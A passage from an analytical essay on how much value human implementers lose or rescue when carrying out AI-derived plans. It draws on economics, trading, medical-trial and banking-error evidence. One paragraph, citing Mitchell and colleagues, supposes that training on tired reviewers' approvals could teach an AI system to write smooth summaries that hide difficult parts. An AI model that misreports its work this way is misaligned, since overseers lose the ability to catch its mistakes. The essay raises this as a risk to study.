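The extra force punishes the ruler but also costs the government money, so the government would use it only if it expected the ruler to work hard afterwards in return. It therefore has to give control back to the ruler. A government that could commit to a long-term plan would instead make its first intervention permanent, because that threat would motivate the ruler most.

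Once the cycle has begun, the ruler always works hard, so every later punishment is for bad luck. The government punishes him anyway because he would otherwise stop working. If his job becomes harder, the punishments become harsher and more frequent. Repeated interventions are therefore poor evidence that an intermediary is incompetent.

Padró i Miquel and Yared illustrate the model with early imperial Rome, which held its long frontiers with at most 350,000 soldiers by relying on client states and tribes. In the model, the government can also take over permanently, as happened in Awadh, if extra force adds too little to the punishment to be worth using. If a new ruler is easy enough to install, the government replaces the old one instead of intervening.

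An AI operator differs from this government in ways that mostly make permanent bypass more likely. The pharmacy chain's software records when the clerk opened each recommendation and what she typed, so her effort is far easier to observe than the ruler's. The chain can also easily hire another clerk. Most importantly, the government gives back control because direct control is expensive and works less well than a diligent ruler. Neither reason applies if a machine matches the clerk at lower cost. The chain might then automate her step for a month after a bad run of errors, but it would have no reason to return the step to her afterward.

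The model fits better where the implementer is an institution. A company whose AI system recommends treatments cannot easily see how carefully a hospital follows them, and it cannot run the hospital itself. When results are poor, the company may audit the hospital or supervise it closely for a while, and then leave it to its work again.

### Failures that the system causes

Bypassing human implementers may still be a bad idea where it is possible. If the AI system has made them worse at their work, replacing them leaves the cause in place. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine does more, people get less practice for the moment when they must step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, describing experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is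 correct if it passes its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the damage could compound. Developers often use people's approvals to train AI systems. A tired person approves whatever reads smoothly, so training on her approvals may teach the system to write smooth summaries that hide the difficult parts, which would make mistakes even harder for the next person to catch. This possibility follows from how training works, and they do not claim to have observed the whole cycle.

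The proposed remedies change the implementer's job instead of abolishing it. A clerk who reviews an AI system's recommendations could write down her own estimate before she sees the system's. Her employer could plant known errors in the recommendations and give her a break or more training if she misses them. She could regularly do some of the work without AI and rotate with colleagues. Her employer could also allow only people who don't benefit when the system's output goes through to approve it. Some of these measures, such as planted errors and rotation, still work when her judgement has already slipped.

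One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that she must authorise while a long plan is already running. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem, but explanations can be wrong, and people may trust them without checking. A third is that well-aligned AI will need no oversight, to which Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such a system.

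They wrote a position paper and did not test the remedies together. They also concede that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. An operator could reasonably object that breaks and practice cost money and that a machine needs neither, but this objection holds only if nobody will ever have to take over when the machine fails. Otherwise, the cost of the machine includes keeping someone competent to take over.

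### Paying people to disagree

People can also follow bad advice because disagreeing with it doesn't pay. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who either accepts an AI system's answer or works out her own. She earns γ for a correct answer and loses β for a wrong one, and working it out costs her effort worth λ. If PA is the AI's chance of being right and PH is hers, she accepts its answer whenever

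PA ≥ PH − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a person can either accept an AI's answer or work out the case herself. A correct answer earns her $2, a wrong one costs her $2, and thinking takes effort she values at 40 cents. If she would be right 90% of the time, she accepts the AI's answer whenever it is right at least 80% of the time. She makes more mistakes than she needs to, but not out of carelessness, since the extra accuracy is worth less to her than the effort. Suppose she also gets a bonus for each case she solves correctly by herself, equal to the value of her effort divided by her chance of being right (λ/PH, about 44 cents here). She then accepts the AI's answer only when it is at least as likely to be right as she is.

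Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people who classified 30 distorted images with an AI system's help. People and the AI were about equally good at ten of the images, the AI was better at another ten, and people were better at the rest. One group earned six pence for each correct answer. A second earned three pence, plus three more if they solved the image without the AI. A third earned three pence, plus six more if they solved it without the AI when the AI's confidence was low. The maximum payment was £1.80 in every group.

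The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and made people and AI more accurate as a team. The flat bonus led people to pursue the extra pay at the expense of accuracy. An operator that pays for independent thinking everywhere may make its implementers less accurate and then blame them for the results.

Accuracy bonuses become very expensive when the AI is nearly always right. The targeted scheme also avoids part of this problem, because it pays nothing extra on cases where the AI is confident. But it only works if the AI's confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong. The experiment also paid people a few pence to label images, which is very different from a job where overruling the system might annoy a manager. It does show that incentives can cause overreliance, so an operator should look at how it pays people before concluding that they cannot do the work.

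### Time to find a mistake

The implementation gap counts every hour of delay as a loss, but a slow plan is also one that someone can still stop. While the clerk's transfer waits, a corrected sales report may arrive, or the southern depot may telephone to say that its shelves are full. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile if

b × h × L > (1 − b) × d × V

Here b is the share of plans that are bad, h is the rate at which bad plans are discovered, and L is the loss from carrying out a bad plan. A good plan is worth V and loses value at the rate d. This illustration does not come from the literature.

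Slowness is a useful safeguard when a planner is unreliable, but it becomes an expensive one as the planner improves. Suppose a good plan is worth $100 and loses 3% of its value for each day of delay, while a bad plan would cost $150. If one plan in ten is bad, a short delay is worthwhile as long as it takes less than about five and a half days, on average, to discover that a plan is bad. If one in a hundred is bad, the average must be less than about half a day.

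A built-in delay would only partly replace a slow human clerk. The chain could hold each transfer for a day before a machine carries it out, much as stock exchanges use trading halts and speed bumps. This would preserve the time to find mistakes without a clerk. But time helps only if someone is looking or new information reaches the system, and a clerk who has to handle the transfer is at least likely to read it. An operator under competitive pressure can also shorten a timer much more easily than it can make a person work faster.

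This matters more in an economy of weak links. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to a single link can do great harm, so the bottlenecks that delay the benefits of AI may bring its dangers sooner. His example is someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The same reasoning applies to a bad plan carried out quickly at a step that everything else depends on.

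### People who can refuse

An implementer can also refuse. The clerk might decline to send out antibiotics that she knows the manufacturer has recalled, or an official to carry out an unlawful order. A plan that needs many people gives each of them a chance to refuse. If ten people must act, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of refusing a plainly harmful order, all ten comply only about 11% of the time. If one person with the same chance of refusing approves the plan and machines do the rest, it goes ahead 80% of the time.

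In practice, refusals are not independent, because people tend to watch what their colleagues do and obey the same superior. Many people comply, as the native guards of colonial Africa did when they organised forced labour for the governments that employed them. Refusing does not always stop the plan, either. The king of Awadh refused to sign away his government and lost it anyway. People must also understand what they are part of to refuse for good reasons, and a plan divided into small enough tasks may look harmless to everyone who handles it.

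People can also refuse good plans. A clerk who distrusts the system may leave patients without medicine, so the power to refuse is justified only if its benefits outweigh the loss of the useful plans it blocks. They may not when plans are routine and errors are easy to reverse. The power is most valuable when an operator might want something that harms other people. Such an operator has a strong reason to remove anyone who could refuse, so if implementers stay, it will probably be because the law requires them.

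### Outsiders who exploit a fixed rule

Full automation has another weakness when the system relies on reports from people with a stake in its decisions. Suppose the manager of the southern depot wants as many boxes as possible, however many he already has. If the program sends more boxes to anyone who reports a shortage, everyone will report one. If it sends the same number whatever he reports, he gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth, so his reports may be worthless.

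Iakovlev (2026) proves in *Adversarial Elicitation* that sending some cases to a decision-maker with discretion can guarantee a better result. Suppose a program handles half the cases, sending a full lorry to managers who answer "short" and nothing to those who answer "full". A person handles the rest and interprets the answers as she thinks best. Managers will use both answers only if both bring the same delivery on average, so she must do the opposite of the program. She will do that only if the managers who say "full" are the ones who are short. In the one informative outcome, every manager lies predictably, so she can work out the truth.

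The program does badly here because it treats the false answers as true. But the larger its share of the cases, the less it has to favour one answer to balance her influence. If it handles 99% of them, the difference in how well it treats the two answers only has to be about 1% of what it was when she and the program shared the cases equally. The program still benefits from informative answers. In Iakovlev's terms, full automation is never *worst-case optimal*, meaning that it never gives the best guarantee against people who answer in the way that hurts the operator most.

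The result depends on narrow conditions. The outsider must know something useful, be able to say anything without penalty, and want the same outcome whatever the truth is. Iakovlev also sets aside the case in which everyone always gives the same answer, which his mechanism cannot prevent. The gain can be small, as in his health insurer example, where the guaranteed payoff rises from about 0.21 to 0.23. The person must also interpret the answers correctly, which is a lot to expect of someone whose attention has faded as Mitchell and colleagues describe.

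Where the conditions hold, as they might in lending, bail or audits, the argument supports keeping a few people with real discretion. It does not support keeping most implementers, because the share of cases humans handle can be as close to zero as the operator likes. The mathematics also does not require a human decision-maker, so a second AI system could fill the role if it were free to depart from the rule and the outsiders knew it.

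## How much of a plan is lost in human hands

Whether an operator gains by bypassing people depends on how much of a plan those people lose in carrying it out. Investors have tried to measure this loss for decades. A fund manager who decides to buy a share usually passes the order to a trading desk, and the price can rise before the desk has bought anything.

The measure is called implementation shortfall, after Perold's (1988) *The Implementation Shortfall*. Hasbrouck (2015), in *Transaction costs*, defines it as the profit on an imaginary "paper" portfolio minus the profit on the real one. The paper portfolio contains every share the manager decided to buy, at the price when she decided, with no fees.

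Suppose she decides to buy 10,000 shares at $100.00, an order worth $1 million. By the time the desk releases the order, the price is $100.25. The desk buys 8,000 shares at an average of $100.40 and fails to get the other 2,000, and the price closes at $101.00. The paper portfolio makes $1 on each of 10,000 shares, or $10,000. The real one makes 60 cents on each of 8,000 shares, or $4,800. The shortfall is $5,200, or 0.52% of the order:

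| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 8,000 shares × $0.25 | $2,000 |
| Execution | 8,000 shares × $0.15 | $1,200 |
| Unfilled shares | 2,000 shares × $1.00 | $2,000 |

The split between delay and unfilled shares is partly a convention. AnalystPrep's *Approaches to Asset Allocation* credits Wagner (1991) with listing delay separately. A desk that calculated the cost of delay on all 10,000 shares would report $2,500 for delay and $1,500 for the unfilled shares, but the total would be the same.

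Much of this cost arises even when people are quick and careful. According to CFA Study Guide's *Trade Cost Measurement*, the desk usually delays because it is working out the best way to trade. Instant trading by machine would still incur execution costs, because a large purchase pushes up the price. *Tradable Risk Factors for Institutional and Retail Investors* compares standard investment strategies on paper with versions that investors could actually trade, and finds a gap of 2% to 4% a year. That gap consists of trading costs and the profit investors give up by trading less to avoid them.

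In a famous example from Leinweber (2002), *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management*, the paper portfolio of the investment newsletter Value Line returned 26.2% a year from 1979 to 1991, while the real Value Line fund returned 16.1%. Over those twelve years, $10,000 would have grown to about $163,000 on paper and $60,000 in the fund. The fund made the trades that the newsletter recommended, but it waited a little after publication to avoid buying ahead of subscribers. Because this delay was a policy, faster staff would not have shortened it.

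Leinweber also analysed 13,651 share purchases, worth nearly $2 billion, that a large American pension fund made in 1991. Small orders that everyone expected to be cheap caused a disproportionate share of the costs. Large orders, which mostly went to brokers who charged higher commissions, cost less than expected. People seem to have done well on the difficult orders, which got their attention, and badly on the routine ones. If so, an operator could recover much of the loss by automating only the routine orders.

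### Adding the plans that people rescue

The same division works for AI-derived plans, with two changes. Unfilled shares become actions that nobody took, and a fourth part covers plans that were better left undone:

gap = delay + error + omission − rescue

*Delay* is the value lost because people acted late. *Error* is the value lost because they made mistakes in trying to follow the plan. *Omission* is the value lost because they did not act on a good plan, whether they refused or forgot. *Rescue* is the loss they prevented by departing from a bad plan.

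Traders don't separately record losses avoided by departing from a plan. If the share in the example had closed at $98, the paper portfolio would have lost $20,000 and the real one $19,200, so the shortfall would have been minus $800. Not buying the other 2,000 shares would have saved $4,000, but only by luck, since nobody at the desk had judged the purchase to be a mistake. An implementer of an AI-derived plan, however, may depart from it on purpose and for a good reason.

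Leaving out rescue can change an operator's judgment of an implementer. Suppose that in one month the pharmacy chain's clerk costs it $5,000 through delay, $2,000 through errors and $3,000 through good transfers she never made. She also stops transfers that would have lost the chain $6,000. The true gap is $4,000, but an operator that counts only her failures will report $10,000. Rescue is also the hardest part to count, because the loss it prevents never appears in the accounts.

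### Medical advice that never arrived

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) is a randomised trial of how well people use advice from large language models. The data are from August to October 2024, and the models used (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now long out of date.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in the scenarios, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Each person could consult one of the three models, except those in the control group, who could use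 whatever they would normally use at home.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named at least one relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these people and named relevant conditions more often.

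It would be easy to conclude that people threw away nearly two-thirds of what the models knew. The conversations show a more complicated loss:

| Who gave the answer | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a person | about 69% |
| Person, after that conversation | below 34.5% |
| Second model playing the patient, after a conversation | 60.7% |

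About 26 percentage points were lost before the model had mentioned any relevant condition. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out important information, though in seven of those the person supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care.

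At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the person's answer. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation and left the person to choose among them. Only 34.0% of the suggested conditions were correct, and people chose little better than chance, since 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

Of the four parts, this was mostly error, and a poor interface caused much of it. The fourth row of the table supports that reading, because more than half of the drop from 94.9% remained when Bean and colleagues had a second model play the patient. However, the simulated patients' success rate at naming a relevant condition in a given scenario did not predict people's success rate, so the two losses may have had different causes.

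The gap also depends on the outcome measured. People lost at least 60 percentage points on naming conditions but only about 12 on choosing what to do, which matters more to a sick person. Anyone who always followed the models' advice on what to do would still have been wrong in nearly 44% of cases.

An operator could not have closed the gap by removing the patient either, because only she can report her symptoms. The models scored well alone because doctors had already written those symptoms down. A better interface could prompt her for them, as a doctor does.

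Medical training doesn't necessarily close the gap either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system's help than without it, and worse than the system alone. In another, doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. Both studies predate 2025, and newer models should score higher on medical tests, but Bean and colleagues found that such scores did little to predict how well people would do with a model's help. The gap will grow if models improve but people's conversations with them do not.

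### Managers who overrule the machine

In shops and offices, managers often receive a clear recommendation and reject it. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment with a system that recommends when and how much stock a store should order. Store managers kept postponing orders the system had recommended and rushed to place orders it had not. They chose to delay, so working faster would not have reduced the delay.

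The most detailed evidence on overruling comes from hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they liked. The data from after the test was introduced cover 445 managers and about 91,000 hires.

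Turnover was the firms' main problem, since half of the workers left within about 99 days, after weeks of paid training. Introducing the test increased new workers' tenure by about 25%. So although people were free to ignore the plan, they carried out enough of it to gain a large benefit.

Employers could probably have gained more from the ratings if managers had overruled them less often. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired workers who left about 6% sooner, or roughly six days sooner for the typical worker.

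The difference between workplaces was larger. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that the test lengthened tenure by about 45% at workplaces where the rate of exceptions was one standard deviation below average, but by only about 9% where it was one standard deviation above.

If managers rejected green applicants because they knew something the test did not, the applicants they chose instead should have stayed longer. Hoffman and colleagues could check this because the same firm hired some rejected applicants in a later month. Greens stayed about 14% longer, and yellows 12% longer, than the reds whom managers had hired ahead of them. Greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of hires, showed no sign that managers had given up tenure to get more productive workers.

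This is good evidence that the managers' refusals lost value on balance, but it does not come from an experiment. The data do not include job offers, so a green applicant who turned down an offer looks the same as one the manager rejected. The company that sells the test supplied the data but did not do the analysis. Hoffman and colleagues add that their result may not apply to skilled work, where other research has found managers' judgement valuable, and that restricting managers' freedom could demoralise them.

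Judges who overrule an algorithm have an even worse record. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. An operator with these results could stop everyone from overruling the algorithm, or it could identify the remaining 10% of judges and let only them do so, which would keep the helpful overrides and remove many of the harmful ones.

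### Where departing from the plan helps

People do better where the machine has less data. Kesavan and Kushwaha, in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), ran an experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides significantly reduced profit overall, but the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones.

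A plausible explanation is that a new product has little sales history for the tool to use, while a merchant may have heard from customers or suppliers about what is coming. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which summarises research on forecasting at a large retailer, supports this. Managers improved forecasts by overriding the model selectively when historical data were limited or conditions very uncertain. They made forecasts worse when colleagues pressured them or their incentives did not favour accuracy.

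A plan can also be hard to follow. At the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, a program tells workers which items to pack into which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages and that these departures slowed packing. Sometimes workers had information that the program lacked and found a better solution, but at other times they were unable or unwilling to follow a complicated instruction exactly.

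Sun and colleagues changed the program and left the workers in place. Their version predicts when a worker is likely to switch to a larger box and adjusts the instruction beforehand. In a large experiment, they randomly assigned orders to the old program or the new one. On the packages the new version targeted, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the old program, and average packing time was 4.5% lower.

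These savings suggest that part of the original loss lay in the plan. If a program assumes people can pack every box perfectly, it will count it as a human failure whenever they cannot, even if no worker could have done better. The result on paper, V*, is then too high, which makes the gap too large. This problem is probably common. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, observe that algorithms meant to assist people have repeatedly failed to improve their decisions, and that designers often focus on predicting outcomes without modeling how a recommendation will change what a person decides.

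### Making a fair comparison

To learn whether a machine would do better than people, an operator has to give both the same work. In the medical trial, the models had complete scenarios when they answered alone, whereas people had to hold a conversation. Comparing brokers who handle large, difficult orders with a program that handles small ones would be equally misleading.

Overruled recommendations also differ from the rest, because people overrule a plan when they think something is wrong with it. If the clerk rejects a tenth of the transfers, the machine's record on the other nine-tenths is little guide to how it would have done on those she rejected. The chain could find out by carrying out a random half of the rejected transfers and comparing the results with the other half, as long as none of them is dangerous. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments to measure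 the effect of human intervention at Zalando, a European online retailer where algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. Experiments are harder where only one of the outcomes can ever be observed, as when a judge keeps a defendant in custody and the court can't see how he would have behaved on bail.

Counting only completed plans can also mislead, as Hasbrouck shows with an example from trading. A fund tests two ways of buying shares. It can pay the asking price at once, which costs five cents a share more than the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. Or it can offer a lower price and wait, which costs five cents less than the midpoint if the purchase goes through. Among completed purchases, waiting saves ten cents a share. But the purchases that fail are mostly of shares whose price has risen, so the fund misses its best investments. In Hasbrouck's simple model,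 counting the failures eliminates the whole advantage. Counting only completed work would likewise overstate the performance of a clerk who enters only the easy transfers, or of a machine that passes its difficult cases to a person.

The comparison should also include the machine's errors. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall that automatic pricing once produced a $23 million textbook. Another failure priced thousands of products at a penny and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone reading those prices would probably have noticed. Language models have similar weaknesses. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported that leading AI systems excelled at some difficult tasks but still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work. That weakness may shrink quickly, but it matters most in jobs where nobody checks each step.

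A short trial will usually miss rare, expensive errors. Suppose the pharmacy chain lets a machine enter 500 transfers and no disaster occurs. By a standard statistical rule, the chain can be 95% confident only that the rate of disasters is below three in 500, or about one in 167. At that rate, disasters costing just $1,000 each would add $6 to the average cost of a transfer. That could cancel the machine's advantage over the clerk, and only a longer trial could rule it out. The clerk may cause rare disasters too, but the chain probably has years of her records to check.

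A fair test also has to put people under their normal load. The participants in the medical trial earned £2.25 each and had no symptoms. Real patients would care more about the answer and might be more careful, but they might also be frightened or in pain. A test at work can be wrong in either direction too. A clerk who knows that her employer is timing her, and who has ten transfers to enter instead of 300, will look faster and more accurate than she usually is. If the chain tests her the week it installs a new screen, she will look worse. The fairest figure would come from several ordinary months, with the usual queues, interruptions and faulty forecasts.

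## What happened to human execution in automated trading

Securities firms have used computers to choose trades since at least the 1980s, and at first people carried out those trades by hand. Algorithms now dominate the markets, but people still enter large orders, install the software and watch the screens. A small number still trade face to face on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE).

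### A robot at the keyboard

Thomas Peterffy, a computer specialist who became an options trader, was one of the first to value stock options with computer models. *Thomas Peterffy*, a profile by the futures industry trade association FIA, credits him with developing handheld computers for floor traders in the early 1980s. The computer helped value an option, and a person made the trade.

In 1987 Peterffy's firm obtained a terminal for Nasdaq, a stock market without a trading floor, where traders typed their orders into a computer. Peterffy did not want to type the orders, so he and his engineers wired the terminal to their own computer, which chose trades and sent them by itself. A senior Nasdaq official saw the arrangement, objected that traders had to enter every order through the keyboard, and gave the firm a week to comply (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2012).

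The engineers built a machine with rubber fingers that pressed the keys. It satisfied the rule, and on busy days it typed so fast that it sounded like a machine gun. The main evidence for this story is Peterffy's own recollection in an interview that Public Radio Tulsa (2015) carried.

Nasdaq's rule required orders to be entered through a keyboard but did not require a person to type them. A typist would probably have added little anyway. Someone copying orders from one screen to another slows the firm down but has neither the time nor the information to question an order. If Nasdaq had wanted a person to consider each trade, it would have needed a rule requiring that.

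Nasdaq began automating execution in 1984, for orders of under 1,000 shares in 25 stocks, according to *Transformation & Regulation*, the SEC Historical Society's history of American share trading. A smaller exchange had introduced a similar system sixteen years earlier. Nasdaq fully automated execution only after the crash of October 1987, when investors complained that dealers were not answering their telephones. Since the technology had existed for years, the dealers' public failure appears to have prompted Nasdaq to complete the change.

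### Seconds saved on the trading floor

The NYSE kept human traders for longer. A dealer called a specialist managed trading in each stock and published its current prices by hand. An investor who wanted a large number of IBM shares would send a floor broker to stand where IBM traded and buy a few at a time, to avoid pushing up the price. The exchange began routing small orders automatically in 1976, but the SEC Historical Society observes that that decade's technical improvements all protected the specialist's position.

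Computer programs later took over much of the floor broker's work because they can cheaply split a large order into small pieces and time each one. Specialists' share of trading volume also fell, from about 16% in January 1999 to about 2.5% in May 2007.

Towards the end of that period the exchange introduced its Hybrid Market, which greatly increased automatic execution. The first phase of a pilot cut the average time to complete an order from 14 seconds to 9, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Hybrid Shrinks Turnaround Time*. Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, studied the change made at the end of 2006, which cut the execution time of market orders (orders to trade immediately at the best available price) from 10 seconds to less than one.

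Prices became more efficient, meaning they contained less random noise. But it became more expensive to trade immediately because of a wider *bid-ask spread*, the gap between the price at which dealers will buy a share and the higher price at which they will sell it. Hendershott and Moulton attribute the wider spread to *adverse selection*, the dealer's risk of trading with someone who has better or newer information.

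Suppose a share is worth $50.02, and a dealer offers to buy at $50.00 and sell at $50.04. The dealer makes two cents on an ordinary trade. Then news raises the share's value to $50.20, and a fast trader buys at $50.04 before the dealer can change the price, which costs the dealer 16 cents. If one trade in 20 is like this, the dealer still makes about a cent per trade on average. If one in eight is, the dealer loses money and has to widen the spread. A ten-second delay gives the dealer some time to see the news first.

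An earlier reform had the opposite effect on spreads. In 2003 the NYSE phased in software that published each share's best prices automatically, replacing the specialists' manual quotes. Hendershott reports in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* that adverse selection then declined and spreads narrowed, particularly for large companies. A plausible explanation is that the effects differed because the exchange automated different human steps. The 2003 software would have helped everyone keep their prices up to date, whereas the Hybrid Market also made it easier to trade against outdated ones.

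The Hybrid result also complicates an operator's break-even calculation, which compares a clerk with a machine as if nothing else changed. When a whole market becomes faster, the cost of trading changes too, so a fund can save nine seconds on every order and still pay more for its shares.

### Closing the floor in 2020

The NYSE closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020, after several of its employees tested positive for coronavirus. The floor reopened on 26 May with far fewer traders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). Electronic trading continued throughout, so the closure was a rare test of what the people still working on the floor had contributed.

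In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) used difference-in-differences. They compared the change in the shares affected by the closure with the change over the same period in a control group. If pricing errors rose from 5 cents to 8 cents in the affected shares and from 5 cents to 7.8 cents in the control group, for example, they would attribute only the extra 0.2 cents to the closure and the other 2.8 cents to the pandemic's effect on the whole market.

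They found that closing the floor widened spreads and made prices less accurate. The effect was modest. The University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works, puts the increase in pricing errors at 2% to 6%, so a typical error of 5 cents would have become 5.1 to 5.3 cents. Roesch gives two reasons for the effect. People on the floor pass on information that electronic trading cannot, and clients can give a broker some freedom over when and how to trade.

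March 2020 was unusually turbulent, and a control group removes this effect only if both groups would otherwise have reacted in the same way. Brogaard and colleagues also examined two partial reopenings of the floor, which makes it less likely that the March panic produced the result.

The exchange's own study made the larger claim that floor traders saved investors millions of dollars a day, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* But the floor distinguishes the NYSE from its competitors, so the exchange had a reason to want that result. Closing the floor had not caused a significant loss of market share, which suggests that most customers either did not notice the extra cost or did not think it was worth switching exchanges to avoid.

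The people the closure sent home had kept their jobs through decades of automation. Programs had taken over the routine orders, leaving them the work where conversation and judgement helped most. Their value in that work is good evidence for keeping them, but it doesn't justify bringing back the specialist who took ten seconds to fill an ordinary order.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. *Final Notice* (2024), a decision by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes the error almost minute by minute. The order screen had one field for the value of a basket of shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion, more than 7,600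 times the intended amount.

The trader checked the size of the order, but a data feed had failed that morning and the software used −1 in place of the index price. The box the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, which matched the number the trader expected, although other boxes showed the correct total. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that a trader could override, then clicked "OK" on a final box that gave the total as about $196 billion.

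The bank's software stopped most of the order anyway. Some of its limits were *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, and others took effect after an algorithm called CitiSmart had started selling the shares.

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| CitiSmart did not accept part of it | 7 | $7 billion |
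| CitiSmart started to sell part of it, then suspended it | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it. One index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. The loss could have been far larger if the algorithm had sold faster, but it was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to find the mistake.

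The people responsible for catching such errors missed this one. The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave, and the team covering for it failed to act on 284 alerts. As the market fell, the covering team called other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. A third team's system filtered out nearly all the alerts, and that team sent an email about the order 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled it. The trader had noticed the error on a different screen, which showed the bank's exposure moving rapidly in the wrong direction.

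The two regulators that fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million put much of the blame on its controls. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) criticises warnings that a trader could easily click through. Both regulators found that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a block since 2013.

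Citigroup responded within two weeks by introducing a hard block on baskets above $4 billion and lowering the maximum for a single order within a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. These changes kept a human trader in the process. They also protect the bank mainly against enormous mistakes, because a basket just under $4 billion would still be almost 69 times the size the trader intended. For baskets below $4 billion, the bank still depends on someone reading the warnings.

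### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. This is a well-documented error in manual execution, though no algorithm had planned the payment. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) traces the error to a screen for possible sanctions breaches, which had stopped four payments totaling $280 on their way to an account in Brazil. The bank quickly cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system.

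Citigroup's technology team told a payments employee to enter payments by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used. The amount field already contained 15 zeros that the employee needed to delete but did not. A second person, assigned to check the transaction, also missed the error, and the payment went through at the start of the next business day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes later. Citigroup reversed the entry within hours, and no money left the bank.

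Two of the bank's employees failed here and one succeeded, but the screen made the failure likely. The employee was doing an unfamiliar task that existed only because the automatic process had broken down. This is an example of Bainbridge's irony of automation, because the bank had automated the easy payments and left the strange one to a person. A limit on the amount would have caught the error without anyone having to notice it, since no customer could be owed $81 trillion.

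Citigroup said the episode supported its efforts to eliminate manual processes and automate controls. Estrada (2025), in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, also treats manual work as the risk, but adds that skilled accountants remain essential. Another employee pasted an account number into the dollar amount field and almost credited a customer with $6 billion. The bank then introduced a tool that examines unusually large payments. FStech's *Citi narrowly avoids $6bn copy-paste error* describes the tool as companywide.

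It is less clear whether people in general are to blame. The Irish Times reports that Citigroup had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before, and that former regulators and risk managers considered errors of this size unusual at American banks. If other banks, which also employ people, really have fewer such errors, then Citigroup's screens and procedures probably caused many of its own, and better ones would help even if the same people stayed. But banks do not have to report near misses, so nobody can properly compare them.

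### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out a chain of small human decisions that began nine years earlier:

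1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
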